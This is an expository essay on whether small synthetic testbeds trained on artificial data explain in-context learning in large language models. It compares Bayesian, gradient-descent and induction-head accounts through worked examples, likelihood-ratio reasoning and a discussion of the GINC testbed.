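# Whether a Synthetic Testbed That Behaves Like a Language Model Also Works Like One: Evidence From In-Context Learning

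## Few-shot prompting, synthetic testbeds and two standards of realism

In-context learning occurs when a language model adapts its predictions to examples or patterns in its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Its best-known form is few-shot prompting, in which a user gives the model several worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, followed by a new input, called the query. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. "Marie Curie was" could also continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", and the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality, so only the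 two demonstrations indicate that one should come next.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and classified prompts by their number of demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the demonstrations or recognizes one from training. The mechanism of in-context learning remains an open question, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

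Several mechanisms might explain in-context learning. A model might perform Bayesian inference, averaging the predictions of possible tasks weighted by each task's prior plausibility and fit to the context. It might compute what gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would have produced from the demonstrations. It might use induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Or it might form a compact representation of the task, such as a function vector, which makes a model perform the task when researchers add it to another prompt. Much of the evidence comes from testbeds, which are small models that researchers train on artificial data whose generating rule they know. How well this evidence applies to pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of natural text, depends on how closely the small models resemble the large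 ones.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-3 and most of the testbeds are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and often arbitrary symbols or vectors in a testbed. It is trained to predict the next token. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model answers a few-shot prompt in the same way, by predicting what comes next.

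Inside the model, every position has a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer of the model takes it as input and adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The final vector at the last position determines the prediction.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At position *t* it scores each position *s* up to and including *t*, turns the scores into positive weights *a*(*t*, *s*) that sum to 1, and adds to position *t* a weighted average of what it reads at those positions. A feedforward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Gan and colleagues summarize a formal analysis that divides the work in the same way, with attention heads routing information and feedforward layers doing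 local arithmetic.

In the nationality prompt, "German" and "Indian" can influence the prediction at the final "was" only if attention heads carry information about them forward. In a model the size of GPT-3, it is hard to find out which heads do this and what they carry. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, 96 in each of its 96 layers, and its residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide.

### Why researchers build testbeds

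Besides size, another difficulty is that natural text mixes cases where a model can produce the same output by recalling an association or by copying from the context. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which a model might well continue with "Susie". The model may have stored an association between the two words during training, or it may have searched the context for the earlier "Granny" and copied the word after it.

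In a testbed, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data, and so can make memorization useless or calculate the ideal prediction exactly. The researcher also knows which tasks the training data contained, which Xie and colleagues note is difficult to establish for a large corpus. Training takes little compute. A typical run by Gonon and colleagues takes about a minute on a single graphics card, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their default model has two layers of nine attention heads, so a person can inspect all eighteen. In principle, researchers can inspect language models with public weights in the same way, but those models have far more parts to search.

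Four families of testbed matter most for what follows:

- In regression testbeds, each sequence lists inputs and outputs of a new function, usually a linear one, and the model predicts the output for a final input.
- In Markov-chain testbeds, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and the model has to work out the transition probabilities from the sequence so far.
- In hidden Markov mixtures, unseen states produce the symbols, and each document follows one of several sets of transition rules, which the model has to infer.
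- In formal-language testbeds, a small automaton defines an artificial language, and the model has to continue a sequence of strings from it.

These problems are so different that it is unclear which findings are general, as Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) argue in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. A result about linear functions does not obviously apply to a model that completes sentences about Marie Curie, so anyone who wants to apply it there needs to explain why it should carry over.

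### The signatures that testbeds reproduce

The usual argument is behavioral. Researchers point to a pattern in the outputs of pretrained models, a behavioral signature, and show that the testbed produces it too. Four signatures come up repeatedly:

- **Order sensitivity:** Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same demonstrations could take a model from nearly the best known accuracy down to guessing.
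- **Weak dependence on correct labels:** Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones and saw accuracy barely fall, across 12 models including GPT-3.
- **Accuracy that rises with demonstrations:** on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no demonstrations, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many, as Brown and colleagues report.
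- **A one-shot dip:** on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many.

Some of these targets are less firm than they look. The size of order sensitivity, for example, seems to vary widely between measurements. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 newer models, most of them with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, on ten sets of demonstrations in ten random orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders averaged about 2.0 percentage points, close to the 2.3 points that came from changing the demonstrations themselves. The gap between the best and worst order is larger than the standard deviation, but if accuracies follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of only about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. A testbed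 can easily reproduce the finding that order matters, but to match the size of the effect, researchers must decide which language model and which tasks to match.

The label result also needs care because random labels and flipped labels are different tests. Random labels carry no information about the task's input-output rule, while consistently flipped labels carry information about a different rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, eight demonstrations on each of eight classification tasks. Average accuracy was 69.5% without demonstrations, 79.3% with correct ones and 52.8% with flipped ones. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% without demonstrations to 48.4% with flipped ones. A model that ignored the labels would have stayed near 92%, and one that fully adopted the flipped rule would have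 fallen to about zero. The labels therefore had a large effect, but did not fully override the model's existing associations with the words "positive" and "negative". *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports that in-context learning alone performs very poorly with flipped labels. A testbed whose model ignored labels would reproduce the finding of Min and colleagues but would not match Llama's response to flipped labels.

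The one-shot drop on LAMBADA, from 76.2% to 72.5%, combines the effect of one demonstration with the effect of an unfamiliar fill-in-the-blank layout, because the zero-shot prompts used a different format from the others. Brown and colleagues suggest that models may need several examples to recognize the pattern. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that effect.

### Behavioral and mechanistic matches

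A testbed and a language model have a behavioral match when their outputs agree. The match can be loose, with accuracy rising with demonstrations in both, or strict, with a given prompt change affecting both by the same amount. They have a mechanistic match when the internal computations that cause those outputs agree.

Researchers do infer mechanism from behavior. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab presents the random-label result as support for the Bayesian account, which holds that the inputs, the set of possible answers and the format all help the model locate a task it learned in pretraining, so it can still perform the task when the demonstrations contain wrong answers. The result fits this account, but it would fit equally well with any other mechanism that takes the format and the set of answers from the prompt and the rest from pretraining.

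Comparisons across architectures give a more direct reason for caution. State-space models process a sequence by updating a fixed-size internal state. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared them with attention-based models and hybrids on tasks with flipped labels, where the flipped answer counted as correct. All the models learned the tasks from demonstrations and had qualitatively the same learning curve, although attention-based models gained the most from additional demonstrations. Pure state-space models have no attention heads, so they cannot contain induction heads. They may compute something equivalent by other means, but the shape of the learning curve is not enough to determine whether they do.

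To establish a mechanistic match, researchers have to look inside both models, and they have three main tools. The simplest is an attention score, which measures how closely a head's attention weights follow a pattern. To detect induction heads, Gonon and colleagues use a standard test: they feed the model a random sequence of *K* tokens twice in a row. They then average the weight that each token in the second copy places on the token that followed its first occurrence:

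score = (1/*K*) × Σ *a*(*K*+*t*, *t*+1), summed over *t* = 1, …, *K*

A perfect induction head scores 1, and an untrained head scores about (ln 2)/*K*, or 0.09 for a sequence of eight. The score measures where a head attends but not whether the model's answer depends on that head.

Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a particular part of the network. The researcher disables that part, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much the behavior deteriorates. The result needs a control, because damage to any part of a network may lower accuracy somewhat. Researchers usually ablate other heads chosen at random for comparison.

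Patching replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from a run on another input. For example, a researcher could record one head's output on the nationality prompt and insert it while the model runs on a second prompt, which lists the same people with their professions. If the model then completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" instead of a profession, the head's output carried information about which task to perform. When ablation shows that a behavior needs a component, patching can show what the component contributes.

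### A testbed built around a known mechanism

Gonon and colleagues designed their testbed, Gaussian Match-and-Copy, to produce a particular circuit. Each sequence consists of random vectors drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. The last vector, *q*, is related to only one earlier vector, *m*, at a hidden position: *q* = *Cm* + noise, where *C* is a fixed matrix. The model must output *Ws* + noise, where *s* is the vector right after *m* and *W* is another fixed matrix. Because the vectors are new in every sequence, the model can't memorize pairs and has to find the match and copy its successor.

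Transformers solved this with two kinds of head. Previous-token heads in an earlier layer added information about the preceding token to each position, and induction heads in a later layer used that information to find what to copy. During training, the error stayed flat, fell sharply and flattened again, and the scores for both kinds of head rose close to 1 during the fall. Single-layer models, which can't carry out the two steps in sequence, never solved the task. The paper points to the same pair of heads, and a similar sudden drop in error, in language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

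This is evidence of a mechanistic match, although scores and timing are correlational. A transfer experiment provides stronger evidence. With its trained internals frozen and only its input and output encodings retrained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the model reached 90% accuracy using at most a third of the computation that training from scratch required. The circuit evidently does more than exploit Gaussian statistics. The testbed alone cannot show whether the circuit does the same job when a language model answers few-shot prompts.

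Few testbeds have had even this much scrutiny. Reviewing earlier work, Gonon and colleagues observe that many influential synthetic studies focus on task behavior or learning dynamics and never explicitly probe for induction heads or previous-token heads. Their examples include well-known regression studies and the hidden Markov study by Xie and colleagues. The list is loose, since it also includes the work of Min and colleagues, who tested pretrained models, and a study that skips induction heads may still examine the network for some other mechanism. But the pattern broadly holds. Park and colleagues, whose Markov-chain testbed reproduces an unusually long list of known phenomena, describe their evidence about the model's internals as "preliminary" and place it in an appendix.

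The omission matters because small design choices can change how the model works even when its answers stay correct. If the tokens to match come from a small fixed set, the model can memorize the set and copy only when one of those tokens appears. If the matching token has a different average value from the rest, the model can use that difference to find it without comparing tokens.

Bayes' rule gives the problem a precise form. Suppose a testbed and a language model agree on some signature. The agreement multiplies the odds that they share a mechanism by

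P(agreement | same mechanism) / P(agreement | different mechanisms).

Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations under almost any mechanism that uses them, so for that signature the ratio is close to 1 and agreement is very weak evidence that the two systems share a mechanism. The evidence would be much stronger if the rival mechanisms predicted something else. For which behaviors, and against which rivals, is the ratio large enough for a behavioral match to give reason to believe in a mechanistic one?

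## A worked example: three computations that give the same answer

For very small problems, we can work out by hand what each proposed mechanism of in-context learning would output. Doing so shows how easily different mechanisms can give the same answer, and which changes to the input make their answers differ.

### Predicting the next symbol

A Markov chain has two states, A and B. The latest symbol is A. Earlier in the sequence, A occurred four times and was followed by B three times and by A once. What probability should a model give to B as the next symbol?

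A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior over *p*, the unknown probability that B follows A. Suppose every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, which statisticians call a uniform Dirichlet prior. The four observations have probability *p*³(1 − *p*), so values near 0.75 gain weight and extreme values lose it. The prediction is the average of *p* under the new weights:

∫ *p*⁴(1 − *p*) d*p* / ∫ *p*³(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1/30) / (1/20) = 0.667

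There is a shortcut that avoids the integrals. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on chains with two or three states and derived the ideal prediction for them. If the chain has *k* states, and state *j* came next in *c* of the *N* earlier cases where the chain was in state *i*, then

P(*j* comes next after *i*) = (*c* + 1) / (*N* + *k*)

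The smoothed count rule adds one to the count of every possible transition, so the prediction starts at 1/*k* and moves toward the observed frequency as evidence comes in. Here it gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667 again.

A statistical induction head uses the raw frequency instead. Edelman and colleagues describe weights that would let two attention layers compute it. The layers use the same two steps as the previous-token and induction heads in Gaussian Match-and-Copy. The current A attends equally to every position right after an earlier A. Those positions hold three Bs and one A, so the output for B is 3/4, or 0.75.

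The third candidate is gradient descent on a bigram table, which has one adjustable probability for each transition. The usual loss on the four observations is −3 log *p* − log(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 3/4, so gradient descent run to convergence also gives 0.75.

Two of the three computations agree exactly, and the Bayesian answer is 0.083 lower. If B followed A in a fraction *f* of *N* cases, the Bayesian answer minus the raw frequency is (1 − 2*f*)/(*N* + 2), which shrinks as the context grows. At 75 of 100, the Bayesian answer is 0.745 and the raw frequency is 0.75. On long sequences, a model that fits one rule will fit the other about as well, and papers describe the same models both ways. Edelman and colleagues report that their transformers form statistical induction heads and that performance approaches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture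 Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes a related result as induction heads "effectively implementing a Bayes-optimal estimator".

Short contexts separate the two rules much better. After a single A, followed by B, the smoothed rule gives B a probability of 0.667 and the raw frequency gives it 1. Training pushes a model away from pure counting because the usual loss is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to what comes next. A real attention head may also depart from pure counting if some of its attention falls on positions that don't match, which pulls the answer toward the overall share of B in the sequence. In a short context, this can look much like the influence of a prior.

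Gradient descent can also produce the Bayesian answer if it stops early. Starting from an even split, a single step of the right size on the average loss moves the prediction to 0.667. But the gradient of the average loss depends only on the proportion of Bs, so the same step also gives 0.667 when 75 of 100 cases are B, where the Bayesian answer is 0.745. A researcher who tested only the four-case context and was free to choose the step size could fit either account to the result.

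### Predicting a number

The same thing happens in regression. Suppose the hidden rule is *y* = *wx* + noise, where *w* is unknown, and the demonstrations are (1, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, 3). The query is *x* = 1, so the prediction is the estimate of *w*. All the calculations need only two sums. The squared inputs add up to 3, and the products of input and label add up to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

For the Bayesian answer, let the prior on *w* be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise also have variance 1. The best prediction is then ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimate toward zero. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, state the general formula, in which the amount of shrinkage is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. With one input dimension it reduces to

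*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 1) = 6 / (3 + 1) = 1.5

Gradient descent starts at *w* = 0 and takes one step on the squared error, ½ Σ(*wx* − *y*)². The gradient at zero is −6, so a step with learning rate 1/4 gives *w* = 1.5.

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the step that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1. It can multiply each demonstration's label by the similarity between that demonstration's input and the query, then add up the results. The similarities here are 1, −1 and 1, and the labels are 2, −1 and 3, so the sum is 6. Scaling the sum by 1/4 also gives 1.5.

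Doubling every input and label in the demonstrations, but not the query, gives (2, 4), (−2, −2) and (2, 6). The same values of *w* explain these data equally well, except that the noise matters less. The squared inputs now add up to 12, and the products of inputs and labels to 24. The Bayesian answer rises to 24/13, or about 1.85, while the gradient step and linear attention both rise to 24/4 = 6. Showing each original demonstration twice also separates the Bayesian answer from the other two, but by less.

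| Computation | Original demonstrations | Inputs and labels doubled | Each demonstration shown twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior mean | 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| One gradient step, rate 1/4 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Linear attention, scale 1/4 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Ordinary least squares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table includes ordinary least squares because gradient descent converges to its answer on the original data. A second step at the same learning rate gives 1.875, a third gives 1.97, and later steps approach 2. On the doubled data the same rate is too large, and the estimates swing from 6 to −6 to 18. Getting a prediction from "the model does gradient descent" therefore requires specifying the rate and the number of steps.

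The learning rate of 1/4 was chosen for convenience, and a trained model might not use it. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, derive the best rate for a single linear attention layer when the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution. For three demonstrations in one dimension with noise variance 1, their formula gives 1/6. A layer with that rate would answer 1.0 on the original demonstrations, where the Bayesian answer is 1.5. Mahankali and colleagues also explain that no setting of the layer could match the Bayesian predictor exactly on such data, because the ridge formula divides by a quantity that depends on the inputs and the layer can only multiply and add.

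### Rivals that agree on the training data

The ridge formula and the gradient step with rate 1/4 would agree for every set of labels and every query if the testbed used only the inputs 1 and −1 and always gave three demonstrations. Σ*x*² would then be 3 in every sequence, and both computations would reduce to Σ*xy*/4. Training would also favor that rate, because the gradient step would then match the Bayesian predictor, which no other predictor can beat on average. Test sequences drawn from the training distribution therefore couldn't show whether the model divides by Σ*x*² + 1 or multiplies by a constant.

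With more varied inputs, the agreement is only approximate but can still be close. Wu and colleagues prove that an optimally trained linear attention layer has nearly the same average error as ridge regression when the context is about as long as it was in training. They call the layer a "statistical shortcut" to the Bayesian estimator and stress that it is not the estimator itself. The layer may do worse when the context length changes a lot. It averages over the demonstrations instead of summing them, which reduces this effect. In the example, it would still answer 1.5 if each demonstration appeared twice, while the Bayesian predictor would answer 1.71.

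*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) gives the general version of the doubling test. After training, the layer's prediction contains a fixed matrix that approximately undoes the spread of the training inputs. If the new inputs have twice the spread, their variance is four times as large, and the prediction is about four times too big, just as 1.5 became 6. The layer handles changes to the query or the labeling rule well, but it fails when the distribution of the demonstration inputs changes. Larger transformers with standard attention were more robust in the paper's experiments, so the fourfold error is characteristic of this layer and probably not of transformers in general.

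Larger transformers also have limits. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer models on noiseless polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 within that range, 0.62 with coefficients between −3 and 3, and 27 with coefficients between −10 and 10. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 in the widest range, so the model's answers there were of little use. Least squares stayed exact throughout. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise found that a 12-layer transformer was more brittle than gradient descent on unfamiliar regression targets.

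These results are strong evidence that the models had not learned least squares as a general procedure. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside the training range, because a network could approximate least squares there and break down outside it. Naim and colleagues also show that a standard normalization step at the end of the network caps the size of its predictions, so a model might compute the right answer but be unable to output it. They trained another model without that step, and its error still grew sharply, so the cap alone does not explain the failure.

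The word "Bayesian" has a similar problem, since Bayesian predictors with different priors can give very different predictions on unfamiliar data. In the two-state example, the training data might come from only two chains, equally common, in which B follows A with probability 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. A predictor whose prior contains just those two chains gives B a probability of 0.72 after B has followed A in three of four cases. After 90 of 100 cases, which is typical of the second chain, it gives 0.90 and the smoothed count rule gives 0.89. After 75 of 100, which neither chain would normally produce, it gives 0.89 and the smoothed rule gives 0.745. The predictor can only mix the two chains in its prior, and as evidence accumulates it puts more weight on the one that fits better, even though both are wrong.

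In their Markov-chain testbed, Park and colleagues distinguish between retrieving a chain seen in training and inferring a new one from the context, but they note that both are Bayesian. Retrieval uses a prior limited to the training chains, and inference uses a prior over all chains. For regression, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) compares trained models with an equivalent pair of estimators, each Bayes-optimal for a different distribution of tasks. To find out which prior a model uses, researchers have to test it on tasks that were not in its training data.

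### Rivals that are really two descriptions

The table has identical rows for the gradient step and linear attention, and no choice of data would change that. For a learning rate η and a query *q*, the two predictions are

Σ η*y*(*x* · *q*) = (Σ η*yx*) · *q*

On the left, each label is weighted by the similarity of its input to the query. On the right, the demonstrations first produce an estimate of *w*, which is then multiplied by the query. The two sides are equal for all demonstrations and queries because they differ only in where the bracket is placed, so in the one-layer case it makes no sense to ask whether the model "really" does gradient descent or copies labels by similarity. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives weights with which several such layers carry out several gradient steps.

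Least squares, by contrast, can reach the answer 2 through many small gradient steps or by dividing 6 by 3 directly, and these two computations have different intermediate values. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear attention that computes the answer directly, and describes the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as "still unclear". If two models both output 2 on every such problem, their outputs cannot show which method either one uses, so finding out requires looking for the intermediate values.

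To sort out such cases, cognitive scientists commonly use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analyzing a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how physical parts, or a network's units and weights, carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which explains why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. A register with toothed wheels and one with a chip share that description but work quite differently.

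The smoothed count rule belongs to the computational level, since it specifies the best prediction but not how to compute it. Gradient descent belongs to the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues place induction heads at the implementation level, although "find earlier matches and average what followed" also describes an algorithm. So a Bayesian account and an induction-head account of the same model can both be right. Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can also both be right. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites a good deal of work in which gradient descent approximates a Bayes-optimal predictor.

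*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) is a clear example of a computational-level account. It treats a model's behavior as a weighted average of several strategies, where each strategy's weight depends on its complexity and how well it fits the training data. It predicts the model's behavior throughout training without access to the network's parameters. These predictions are impressive, but because they don't use the network's internals, their success alone can't show that the network stores the strategies separately or computes their weights.

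Saying that a model performs Bayesian inference can also be a claim about its mechanism. Someone might propose that a network represents the candidate tasks, updates a weight for each one as demonstrations arrive, and combines their predictions. If so, researchers should find evidence of those steps in the activations. The proposal could be false even for a model whose outputs are perfectly Bayesian. Much of the apparent conflict between explanations of in-context learning disappears once it is clear whether each one is about outputs or mechanism, though some real conflicts remain. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) discuss the same issue for logic and grammar in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, and note that deciding when one system implements another takes philosophical as well as technical work.

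A computational description is useful even when it is only roughly true. Ku and colleagues recommend looking at where a system departs from the ideal, because the departures give hints about the algorithm. In the token example, an answer of 1 after a single observation would depart from good Bayesian prediction and strongly suggest raw counting.

### How much a signature counts

Weighing a shared signature by its likelihood ratio applies the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* presents as a consequence of Bayes' theorem. Only the ratio matters, so a signature with probability 0.09 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other is as informative as one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The classical school of statistics of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejected the law.

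Some invented numbers show how much depends on the ratio. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a testbed and a language model share a mechanism, and then finds that they share a signature. If the signature is one that most mechanisms would produce, such as accuracy that rises with demonstrations, its probability might be 0.9 if they share a mechanism and 0.8 if they don't. The updated probability is

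0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33

so the match has taught the researcher almost nothing. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.79. The response to doubled demonstrations might be a signature of this stronger sort. If two regression models both answered about 6, where least squares gives 2 and the Bayesian predictor 1.85, it would be hard to explain unless both multiplied by a constant that training had fixed. A failed match on the strong signature would lower the probability from 0.3 to 0.05. Even on the weak signature it would lower it to 0.18, a much bigger change than a successful match brings.

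The second likelihood is hard to estimate because "a different mechanism" covers many possibilities. It is an average over all of them, so overlooking a single mechanism can change the result. If the researcher realizes that half the probability assigned to "a different mechanism" belongs to one that would produce the signature with probability 0.9, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the updated probability falls from 0.79 to 0.44. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some statisticians refuse to assign likelihoods to such mixed hypotheses because the answer depends on how the parts are weighted. That concern seems to apply here, so the formula is more useful for asking which other mechanisms would also produce a signature than for calculating an exact probability.

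Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit between theory and data is weak evidence by itself, because the theory might have fitted any plausible result. In the token example, gradient descent can give any value from 0.5 to 0.75 if the step size can be chosen freely, so an observed 0.667 supports it less than it supports the smoothed count rule, which could only give 0.667.

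A long list of shared signatures may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Otherwise, the probability of each new observation must be conditional on the earlier ones (Hawthorne, 2012, *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions*). Three independent signatures, each with a ratio of 2, raise a prior of 0.3 to 0.77. If the second and third follow automatically from the first, the three together raise it only to 0.46. Tripling the demonstrations after doubling them would likewise add little evidence, because anyone who had already seen the answer 6 would expect roughly the 13.5 that a fixed gradient step gives on the tripled data.

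This matters for testbeds recommended mainly for the number of phenomena they reproduce. Park and colleagues attribute part of their long list of phenomena to one cause, a competition between a few algorithms during training. If they are right, the phenomena that come from this competition are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Philosophers usually hold that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier (2017), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, discuss exceptions, but the rule of thumb is sensible here. A further signature adds most when a mechanism could produce all the earlier ones but not the new one.

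## The GINC testbed and the Bayesian explanation

Xie and colleagues proposed the best-known Bayesian account of few-shot prompting and built a testbed for it, the Generative In-Context learning dataset (GINC). Their account starts with ordinary documents, such as a short biography, which tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers that the text is a biography can therefore predict the next word better. If a model learns to make such inferences during training, it may also make them from a prompt, using "Albert Einstein was German" as a clue to the type of document.

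### How GINC generates documents and prompts

In GINC, a "concept" stands in for a type of document, and each concept is one hidden Markov model in a mixture. Each hidden state pairs an entity (such as Einstein) with a property (such as nationality), and a table of ten entities by ten properties gives the token for each pair. The tokens are arbitrary strings such as "aw". At each step, the entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly. All the concepts share the table and the entity transitions, so they differ only in which properties tend to follow which.

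A program writes each document by picking one of five concepts with equal probability and generating 10,240 tokens from it. The training set has 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens. One token can fill several cells of the table, so seeing it doesn't reveal the state. Tokens repeat across cells more often with a vocabulary of 50 than with 100 or 150, which makes the smallest vocabulary the hardest.

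A prompt also uses a single concept, but the program restarts the hidden Markov model for every demonstration. It picks a random entity, begins from the same property each time, generates 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, and adds a backslash as a separator. The last token of each demonstration is its answer. The query stops one token short, and the correct answer is the most probable next token under the concept. Prompts contain between 0 and 64 demonstrations.

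The restarts make prompts unlike the training documents. In a biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but in the nationality prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could identify the concept despite these unnatural joins.

### Why predicting the next token could mean inferring the concept

A predictor that knew exactly how the training documents arose, but not which concept a given prompt came from, would answer with the posterior predictive distribution:

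P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the usual Bayesian average, with concepts as the possible tasks. With five concepts, the integral is a sum of five terms. If one concept gets nearly all the weight, the predictor has in effect selected it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen despite the joins. Suppose the tokens inside each demonstration favor the true concept over a rival by a factor of 3 on average, while the join before it favors the rival by a factor of 2. Each demonstration and its join then favor the true concept by a factor of 1.5, and ten of them favor it by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If this holds for all four rivals, the weight on the true concept rises from 0.2 to about 0.94.

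Xie and colleagues prove a general version. Write θ* for the true concept, θ for a rival and *k* for the length of a demonstration. The condition is

Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(separator), summed over *j* = 1, …, *k*

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KLⱼ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the token at position *j* favors θ* over θ on average. The right-hand side limits how strongly the restarts and separators can favor θ over θ*. When every rival satisfies the condition, the predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows. If a rival is too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition, confusing the two does limited harm because they make similar predictions.

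Longer demonstrations add terms to the left-hand side only, so they should help even when the extra tokens have little to do with the mapping from input to answer. Xie and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with short LAMBADA passages. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short demonstrations to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%, and using ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small.

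The proof assumes that the model has fit the training distribution exactly. It describes what any such model would output, whether or not the model is a transformer. In the terms of the worked example, this is a computational-level account. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network follows it, and by what steps.

### The signatures that GINC reproduces

Transformers trained on GINC became more accurate as demonstrations grew longer or more numerous. Changes to the training data had the expected effects. With only one concept in training, accuracy stayed flat as demonstrations increased. In-context learning failed when the training data used random transitions, which exposed the model to every pair of neighboring tokens but gave documents no concept. It also failed when prompts came from five concepts absent from training.

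Xie and colleagues tested all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations on a four-layer transformer, and found that order alone changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. They compare this to the behavior of GPT-3. The variation is much larger than in the newer language models that Li and colleagues measured, where the corresponding gap for 24 orders would be about 8 points. The Bayesian account doesn't clearly predict the effect. Order stops mattering in the limit of many demonstrations, but with only four, even the ideal predictor might be sensitive to it, because it expects each token in a document to depend on what came before. Running the exact predictor on the same 240 prompts would show how much of the variation comes from Bayesian prediction itself and how much from the transformer's approximation error.

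The other signature is that accuracy can be higher with no demonstrations than with one or a few. Xie and colleagues found this in a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, where accuracy fell at first and recovered with more demonstrations. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt structure initially interferes with the model's predictions. That could plausibly explain GPT-3's one-shot drop in accuracy on LAMBADA too.

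### The same behavior without attention heads

Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs on GINC. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older kind of network which, like a state-space model, updates a fixed-size memory and has no attention heads. It learned in context anyway, and did so better than the transformers. These are the results for the smallest vocabulary, with 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each:

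| Model | Weights | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

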